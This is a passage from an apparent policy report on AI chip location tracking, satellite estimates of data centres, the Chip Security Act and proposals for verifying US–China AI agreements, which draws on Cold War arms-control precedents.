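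The simplest way to defeat the check is to keep the chip from responding. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond, so the method misses the part of the journey in which most smuggling happens. An owner can also disconnect an installed chip from the internet. If a chip has never responded since its export, smugglers might have it, or its buyer might not have finished building the data centre. BIS would have to send someone to find out.

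### Fingerprints instead of keys

Two of the 2026 papers try to identify a chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips, which are harder for an owner to copy into another device than a key. Tee and Happel make parts of a chip race to update a shared counter and record the order in which they reach it. The pattern differs from chip to chip. It also depends on a number the verifier chooses for each test, so the owner cannot simply reuse a saved answer.

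Researchers tested 24 rented H200 chips with two different numbers, ten times each. Using eight of the ten results as a reference, they matched a new result to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they ran the test twice and used the better match, they were right every time. But a working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, and the researchers have not established that the patterns survive shipping, restarts and changes in temperature.

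The test's running time is also a problem if a verifier wants to combine the test with a ping, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An attacker who made it run one per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise that faster computation would let an attacker move the chip, and suggest using many different tests so that nobody can prepare for all of them. The maker would also have to record each chip's pattern before selling it, so the method would be of little use for chips that have already left the factory.

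Alpay and Alpay measured how long each part of a chip takes to reach different areas of its memory. This timing pattern, the chip's fingerprint, hardly changed over six hours of heavy use. They could also tell two newer chips apart perfectly, but the two were different models. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model differ. Their location test was separate from the fingerprint test and timed replies from the machine that contained the chip. They record both results in one certificate, but a dishonest host could still try to pair a genuine fingerprint from one place with a fast reply from another.

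Chips can also monitor one another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check whether neighbouring systems are still there. This would not show where a group of machines is, but a smuggler would have to move all of them together to avoid detection.

### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared these proposals on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It concluded that the best system would combine pings with physical inspections to investigate suspicious results. It judged pings more robust than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to mail in chips. It also judged them cheaper in the long run than relying on physical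 inspections, because each new data centre adds the cost of another visit.

They disagree with Avellar and Grunewald, who rated mailing in chips as highly as pings. Mailing in chips does have one advantage, since an owner cannot send a missing chip to an embassy, however good their relay is. But a ping can be repeated every hour at almost no extra cost, whereas an owner cannot keep sending chips to the embassy.

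CSET described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software solution would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at less than $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Even the highest server estimate would be only $125 per chip a year if spread across 100,000 chips. But none of these estimates includes the cost of the inspectors who would have to investigate the alarms, and BIS is already short of staff and money.

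CSET also expects only a modest benefit. Pings would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but they have shortcomings that limit their value, and the researchers thought policymakers had paid too little attention to these. The researchers recommended letting companies try different methods before the government imposes one. They also wanted a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and a certified third party to run the servers, because a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest in checking its own customers.

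### What Nvidia and the industry say

Nvidia's public position has changed considerably. In 2025 it campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on exported chips. The association called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable.

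Nvidia's representatives were apparently more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that they had said in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied his account. His word alone is weak evidence because he had an interest in showing that the bill was practical.

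Nvidia's own products support his argument. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can install to monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was also developing location checks based on the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. When MIT Technology Review asked about tracking in October 2026, Nvidia did not answer directly and called the diversion of chips insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had.

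Nvidia went further after a political scandal. On 12 November 2026 Huang resigned as chief executive after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia that American authorities are investigating over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it follows the export rules. Huang returned 11 days later. On 30 November, three days before he was due to testify in a televised Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

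The announcement undermines the claim that tracking is technically impossible, but it does not show that tracking can catch a determined smuggler. Rajaraman and colleagues noted that an operator who installs Fleet Intelligence can also disable or remove it. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the new requirement or what will happen to customers who ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

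The industry's objection that the technology is untested was fair, since researchers have tried it only on small numbers of chips or in simulation. The objection about backdoors is partly fair. A chip that answers a ping needs software that accepts messages from outside, and any such software may contain a flaw that hackers can exploit. But the chip does not need a kill switch, a feature that lets someone disable it remotely.

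Other critics doubt that location is the right thing to check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that the proposal does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. Chinese companies also rent computing power from data centres abroad, which a location ping cannot reveal because the chips stay where they should be. The Commerce Department has started to address this with other rules. On 17 November it announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

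### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored it in the House. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore location checks for advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, the same month the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

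The terms below come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version of the bill offered in June. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other that Commerce adds. Chips inside the United States and chips not meant for data centres are exempt.

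The bill does not require Commerce to choose pings. It lists four options:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements by a reliable company that it still controls all its chips
- ping-based location checks
- any other method that Commerce thinks would work

Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but would not have to. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which might give owners enough warning to prepare, for example by setting up dummy servers.

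| Time after the bill becomes law | What Commerce must do, or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the methods it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Issue the final rules and start requiring a mechanism |
| 2 years | Finish the first yearly review of stronger methods |
| About 4 years | May require the stronger methods that the first review recommended |

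The first version gave Commerce 180 days, rather than a year, to require a mechanism. The June version also weakened the duty to report. The March version required the final rules to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was in a permitted place, but under the June version the rules "may" include that duty. Without it, the government might not learn that a chip had stopped responding, although this is the most likely sign of smuggling that a ping system would produce.

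Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and supporting figures.

The June text provides that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require physical changes to chips or mechanisms that could hinder their work, such as kill switches or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. It leaves Commerce's other legal powers unchanged. The bill would not oblige anyone to build the radio that Rajaraman and colleagues designed, which would halt a chip that failed its checks. Supporters often describe the clause on kill switches too broadly. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly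 forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

In July supporters moved to add the bill to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with two others on exports to China. Beijing denounced the move (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By November the Senate's version contained all three, but the administration had not endorsed them (The Korea Times 2026, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

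On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved including the three measures in the defence bill, the last approval they needed from congressional leaders. Her sources said the measures had changed very little. Congress had not yet published the final text, and both houses still had to vote on the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

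If the bill becomes law, it will let the government find a smuggled chip but not switch it off. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

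## Watching from outside and watching from within

The location checks in the Chip Security Act would rely on the buyer's own machines to show where they are, whereas American reconnaissance satellites needed no help from the Soviet Union. Satellites can also find the largest AI data centres about as easily as they found missile silos. But their images show much less about what the computers inside are doing, so some researchers want to build monitors into the chips.

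### Counting chips from orbit

The research institute Epoch AI publishes estimates of the size of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories. AI chips give off so much heat that large cooling units with fans usually stand around the building or on its roof. Rows of diesel generators provide backup power, and an electrical substation stands nearby. In China a plain building often covers the substation, but its cables are still visible. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less.

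The analysts estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the number and size of its fans, and then calculate:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The equipment overhead accounts for the servers and network around the chips. Epoch sets it at 1.74 for most chips not made by Nvidia.

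The first formula worked very well on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which Epoch calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the cooling-water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 211.7 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion (144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts).

Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is harder to assess. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces its construction from October 2023, when builders cleared the land. The analysts judged that the first building was working in June 2025 because satellite pictures showed the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave. In March 2026 they did not count a second building as fully working, because a crane still stood over it and no vapour rose from its cooling towers.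 By August three buildings were running.

The table below shows how Epoch estimated the number of chips from the fans. Some of the figures come from Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on Epoch's study.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of four buildings, one not yet open | 286 megawatts | Fans in satellite images |
| Share of server racks in use | About 76% | A reported figure for the whole district |
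| IT power of the three open buildings | 170 megawatts | The two figures above |
| Chips in those buildings | About 113,000 | Huawei's estimated chip sales and the power each chip needs |
| Equivalent in Nvidia H100 chips | About 81,000 | Chip specifications |

Only the first figure comes from the images. Epoch reckons that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At Horinger that would mean between 121 and 238 megawatts, and between about 81,000 and 158,000 chips if everything else in the table is right. The site's substation can supply about 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, which supports the estimate of 286 megawatts.

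Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

The type of chip can matter more than the error in the power estimate. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Chinese ones for the same electricity, according to Xataka. If the three buildings at Horinger contained Nvidia's newest chips instead, they would have the computing power of roughly 200,000 H100s, and the fans outside would look the same. Epoch usually infers the type of chip from estimates of what each company has bought. Smuggled chips are the least likely to appear in those estimates, so the method is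 weakest at detecting the chips that matter most to American export officials.

### What the images leave out

Satellite images do not show what a data centre is for, because the same building could be used to train AI models or to run finished ones for users, which is called inference. According to TechNode (2026), the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia. It intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train new models on them. Reporters learned this from people familiar with the plan.

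The images often do not show who uses a site, either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 221 megawatts of IT power, but describes its chips only as "possibly owned and used" by ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. American AI developers also rent computers from larger companies, and both parties often keep secret which building a customer uses. Capacity also does not show how heavily the computers are used. Epoch AI puts average power consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

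Electricity records would help with that last point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI agreements, notes that data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But the records belong to a utility in the suspected country. Drones could take sharper pictures than satellites, from better angles, but they would need that country's permission or have to fly there secretly, as the U-2 did.

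Small sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Eight such sites would roughly match the computing power of Horinger, and none would stand out nearly as much. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellite images probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, or always distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not hidden, since Epoch concentrates on the largest sites.

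An owner could hide a data centre underground or under water, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images with inspections of suspicious sites. *How to Catch a GPU* does not estimate how much concealment it would take to evade a satellite.

Even with these gaps, remote observation could help check a limit on the size of data centres. The negotiators of 1972 limited missile launchers partly because satellites could count them, and a limit on data centres' power use would be convenient for the same reason. But the launcher limit allowed the United States to put more warheads on each missile, and a power limit would similarly allow a country to install more efficient chips.

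Commercial images also make it easier to accuse someone. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research company SemiAnalysis sells businesses estimates based on satellite images, while Epoch publishes its methods. A government that suspected a secret data centre could cite pictures anyone can buy instead of images from its own satellites.

### Sorting the methods by access

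Researchers began listing other ways to check AI agreements before anyone had tried most of them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by whose cooperation each one needs.

| Class | Whose cooperation | Methods | One way to evade them |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Nobody's | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Pump a data centre's heat into a lake |
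| Access-dependent | The suspected state | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Doctor the computer logs |
| Hardware-dependent | The countries that make advanced chips | Location tracking, chips that report forbidden uses | Alter the chip's firmware |

Wasil and colleagues' first class is broader than the 1972 term, which seems to have excluded human agents. It also includes methods that a government could hardly carry out from outside, such as obtaining data on another country's electricity grid through espionage.

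In 2024 they thought more research was needed to turn energy measurements into estimates of computing power. Epoch's formulas now do this for large sites, within the errors described above. They also noted that a country could evade customs monitoring by making its own chips, and Huawei's chips at Horinger are an example.

They expected location tracking to require an international agreement on how to make chips. The Chip Security Act doesn't need one, because the United States can order its own companies to add a check, and foreign buyers can accept it or go without the chips. American officials would collect information from inside other people's property without a treaty, an arrangement that fits none of the three classes well.

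### A monitor inside the machine

The first difference between a satellite and a monitor inside a chip is how well the watched side can judge what each one does. The Soviet Union could use the camera from the captured U-2 to estimate what an American satellite might photograph. The owner of an Nvidia chip has much less evidence. Nvidia writes the firmware and can update it, and a few pages of harmless-looking code might do more than the company declares. Engineers can take sample chips apart, but finding nothing suspicious in a sample does not rule out hidden functions.

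Software inside a chip can also interfere with the work it monitors, whereas a satellite could not switch off a missile. Wasil and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate graphics chips, whose firmware and drivers could detect when the chips were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slow them down. Nvidia did this openly, to make the chips less attractive to miners, but it showed that a chipmaker could sell a product that recognised and limited a particular use.

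These worries surfaced in July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed specially for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the chip to China only weeks earlier, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The regulator cited "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, by the security specialist Schneier (2025), quotes a news report in which the regulator said American AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

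Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoors. The regulator's public claim was weak, since it cited unnamed experts and did not explain how the backdoors would work. But two months earlier, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to require location checks, and American researchers were arguing that existing chips could run them with new software. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether Nvidia had already added such checks, and Nvidia had no simple way to prove that it had not. The tracking software Nvidia introduced that December is not evidence of a hidden feature in the H20, because customers chose whether to install it.

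The summons' effect on sales is hard to measure. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the second quarter of its 2026 financial year, when total sales of the chip fell by $4 billion. But the summons came just after that quarter ended in late July 2025, so it cannot have caused the drop. American restrictions on the chip are a much better explanation.

Chinese companies are nevertheless turning to other suppliers. DeepSeek's planned site would use Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's, a shift that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Fear of backdoors is only one possible reason. The United States bars China from buying Nvidia's best chips, and the Chinese government has used American controls to justify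 heavy investment in its own chip industry. DeepSeek's timetable depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei itself has allegedly relied on foreign supply, using front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Still, a country can escape a supplier's monitoring by buying its chips elsewhere. The Soviet Union had no such way to avoid American satellites. A location check on American chips would reveal nothing about the roughly 113,000 Huawei chips at Horinger, but satellites can still photograph the buildings. If China's own production grows, embedded monitoring will cover a smaller share of its computers, however good the technology is.

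CSIS thinks buyers in other countries may also turn away from American chips. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency backed in the 1990s and whose keys the US government could obtain. Foreign companies used the controversy to sell alternatives. CSIS also mentions Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the F-35 fighter, partly because they worried that the United States could control the planes through their software. Cost was another reason, so the example only suggests that built-in controls put buyers off. A buyer in Malaysia who wants the fastest chips also has fewer alternatives than a government choosing a fighter.

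### Revealing enough but not too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for such refusals in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argue that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show whether it is keeping an agreement, but not so much that a rival can use the information to threaten its security. Where no available method meets both conditions, rivals may keep arming even though a limit would leave both better off.

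Open Skies failed this test because the photographs meant to calm fears of an attack would also have revealed targets. Satellites later took many of the same photographs without needing Soviet permission, and the Soviet government had no easy way to stop them, so they mostly avoided the trade-off rather than solving it. A monitor inside a chip cannot avoid it this way, because the buyer can refuse the chip.

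In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman applied this reasoning to new technology. Better sensors and faster analysis make it easier to detect violations, but also to collect secrets unrelated to an agreement. A government may therefore become more reluctant to let monitoring devices in as they improve.

For AI chips, the trade-off depends heavily on what the monitor records. A ping can reveal as little as which chip replied and the farthest away it could be. That is enough to catch some smuggled chips but doesn't show what models they run. Activity logs on the chips could help an inspector detect a forbidden training run, but they might also reveal when a company trained a model, how large it was and something about how it was built. Logs could support a much more ambitious agreement, but a rival has far more reason to refuse them.

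A ping also carries risks beyond revealing the information it is meant to return. The software that answers it may have flaws, and Tech Policy Press warned that a chip-tracking system could expose the locations of sensitive sites to attackers. These objections would be weaker if the monitor could do only one simple thing and the owner's engineers could inspect it. A general promise from the supplier would not be as reassuring.

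### Baker's nuclear precedent

Supporters of embedded monitoring can reply that Cold War governments also accepted foreign devices on their soil. Baker used the history of nuclear inspections to argue that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than problems states had already managed.

Two of these preparations mattered most. Engineers would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data or software, and governments would need to start with a limited verification system that they could expand later. Baker observed that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. For example, international inspectors began with research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

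Developments since 2023 have resolved part of this argument. Baker expected states to worry about disclosing where their data centres are, but thought the problem manageable because the two superpowers had disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases. Epoch now publishes the locations of many large AI sites, so states have less left to disclose. Researchers have also roughly located machines containing Nvidia chips by timing their replies. But a location test does not show what a chip is computing. Nobody has yet demonstrated a method that a rival would trust for checking training at the scale of a large data centre.

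The idea of starting small has gone less well. The first system the United States is close to requiring is meant to deny chips to China, not to verify an agreement with it. Engineers might still learn from it how to build better monitors. But Baker's nuclear examples were agreements, and each side could learn from them that inspections were tolerable. China may have learned from its experience with the H20 to distrust such devices before anyone has asked it to accept one.

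### Which Cold War device is closest?

The Cold War precedents differed in how close they came to the host's secrets and in how the host protected itself.

| Device | What it recorded | Protection for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations near the test sites, from 1986 | Movements of the ground | Scientists from both countries ran them and shared the data |
| Cables beside nuclear bombs, 1988 | The speed of the shock wave | Both sides agreed to the experiment, and each measured a test in the other's country |
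| Monitors at the gates of missile factories | Missiles leaving the factory | The monitors could not enter the factory |
| Seals and cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Whether anyone had moved or tampered with nuclear material | Cameras did not send live pictures out of the building |

The seismic stations are a poor match for a device inside a chip. They were more like satellites, because they stood outside the test site and recorded signals already travelling through the ground.

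The intermediate-range missile treaty of 1987 and START I provided for monitoring the gates of a few plants. That would be a better model for counting chips as they leave a factory, but it would miss chips already in use. According to Baker, New START dropped the method because it was reportedly expensive and not very useful.

A chip that reports on training is more like the cable placed beside the bomb to measure its yield. The host had reason to worry about what else foreign instruments might record so close to a weapon, so both governments agreed on the arrangements beforehand. That experiment lasted only as long as the test, whereas an AI developer would be accepting a device that stayed beside its secrets for years.

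The nuclear agency's seal is the closest parallel to a simple location check. Each seal is designed to show tampering and has a unique identifier, much as a chip's cryptographic key identifies it when it answers a ping. Inspectors check the seals in person, and American officials would likewise have to visit when a chip stopped replying. However, a seal cannot transmit a company's data or shut down its reactor.

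The nuclear agreements also gave the watched side more control than an embedded chip monitor would. The host could examine inspectors' equipment on arrival and escort them throughout the visit. START I allowed each country to suspend almost the whole verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. With a chip monitor, the supplier would have most of the control, and the owner's main protection would be to disconnect the chip, which would look like cheating.

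Countries without nuclear weapons feared that safeguards inspections would put their civilian nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-weapon states volunteered to accept inspections of their own commercial plants. Baker reports that this offer was critical to easing the concern. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, exempts chips inside the United States.

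## Proposals to check US–China AI agreements

American officials designed chip tracking to keep chips from China, and China has never agreed to it. Since 2025, researchers, some of them Chinese, have worked out how similar tools could check an agreement between the two governments. The governments have agreed only to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

### A draft treaty with a chip register

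In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

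The draft limits the computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would ban training with more than 10^24 FLOP and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for anything above 10^22. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, so the ban would cover training runs as large as some that companies have already completed.

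To enforce such a limit, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be at a declared site. Each government would give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely.

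The threshold of 16 depends on how quickly a hidden group of chips could break the training limit:

time = FLOP limit / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in practice, so 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table gives the draft's figures for larger groups of chips and its ratings of how useful four methods would be to one country checking another.

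| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach the ban | Satellites | Sales records | Inspections | Tracking by firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Not useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Not useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful | Not useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
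| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

A thousand hidden chips could train an illegal model in 12 days, and a satellite might miss them. Sales records from chipmakers, including Huawei, would help more than satellite images. Firmware tracking, the method closest to the location checks in the Chip Security Act, is the least effective, partly because chip owners could refuse the update.

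Sales records do not show where smuggled chips end up. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, but do not show how they arrived at these numbers. Smugglers reportedly brought in a billion dollars' worth of chips in three months of 2025. At $500,000 for 16 chips, that would be about 32,000 chips, or 128,000 a year. The lower estimate is therefore believable, but at that rate a million chips would have taken almost eight years.

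For everything the register misses, the draft relies on national technical means. It copies the 1972 promises not to interfere with them and not to conceal anything deliberately, with two changes. It drops the exception for current construction practices, so China could not defend the buildings that hide many of its data centres' substations as its usual practice. It also counts "cyber" capabilities as national technical means, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether fixing a security flaw that American spies were using would count as interference. The clause protects only means that comply with international law, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on what that allowed under the 1972 version.

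Either country could ask to inspect a suspicious site, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours. But an Executive Council would have to approve the request by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, which the test-ban treaty does not allow. A veto would look bad. The draft also authorises sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes to stop a superintelligence project. These threats might discourage cheating, but they make the treaty much harder to sign. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist and that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

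### Checking what the chips compute

A register shows where chips are but not what they are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concentrates on this gap. It deliberately makes the problem hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly reduce the number of chips needed. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover.

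| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
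| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues found that satellites and spies cannot reliably show which computations another country runs, so the country being checked has to cooperate. One scheme calls for installing simple monitoring devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the evidence without exposing either side's secrets.

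One proposal would rely on privacy-preserving computation. An article in Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that it used the right program and data. The other party sees only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposed a system that would need less advanced technology. The operator would declare which jobs its chips had run, and devices would tap the network. Each side would supply a computer that it trusts. These computers would rerun declared jobs to check whether the results match, and the two sides would compare their findings confidentially. Neither side would have to trust a monitor that the other built into a chip. The verifier's computer would still have to process some of the operator's work,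 so keeping that work secret would be as important as checking it.

Chinese researchers have begun to work on these questions too. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve authors, several of them Chinese. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say that governments must first turn a broad goal into specific, checkable claims. They divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. Judging by their names, these categories seem to cover measures found in other proposals, such as inspectors, cryptographic proofs and network taps. Shih, Song and colleagues warn that some methods are much less mature than others and that all need more testing, with officials and companies involved.

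Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also calls for proof, in the form of tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Parties other than the developers would also hold these records, and cryptography could protect the model and its data. The records would describe how AI systems behave after release, not how many chips a country has, so they would suit an agreement on safe use better than a limit on training.

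### What the governments have agreed

After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. The US government had made no matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared.

In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later Trump and Xi met in Washington. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged them to issue a joint statement, but each government published its own account. According to the American account, the two countries would set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents.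 According to the Chinese account, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", and AI must stay under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese account used only "AI".

Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these arrangements are not arms control because they include no means of verification or enforcement.

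Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had objected, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the meeting Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The guardrails claim needs confirmation, because BigGo Finance is a small financial news site and the official Chinese summary in the Global Times doesn't mention guardrails. On the same day Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI,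 according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of these reports mentions inspections, declarations of chips or any other way to check what was agreed.

### Confidence-building measures first

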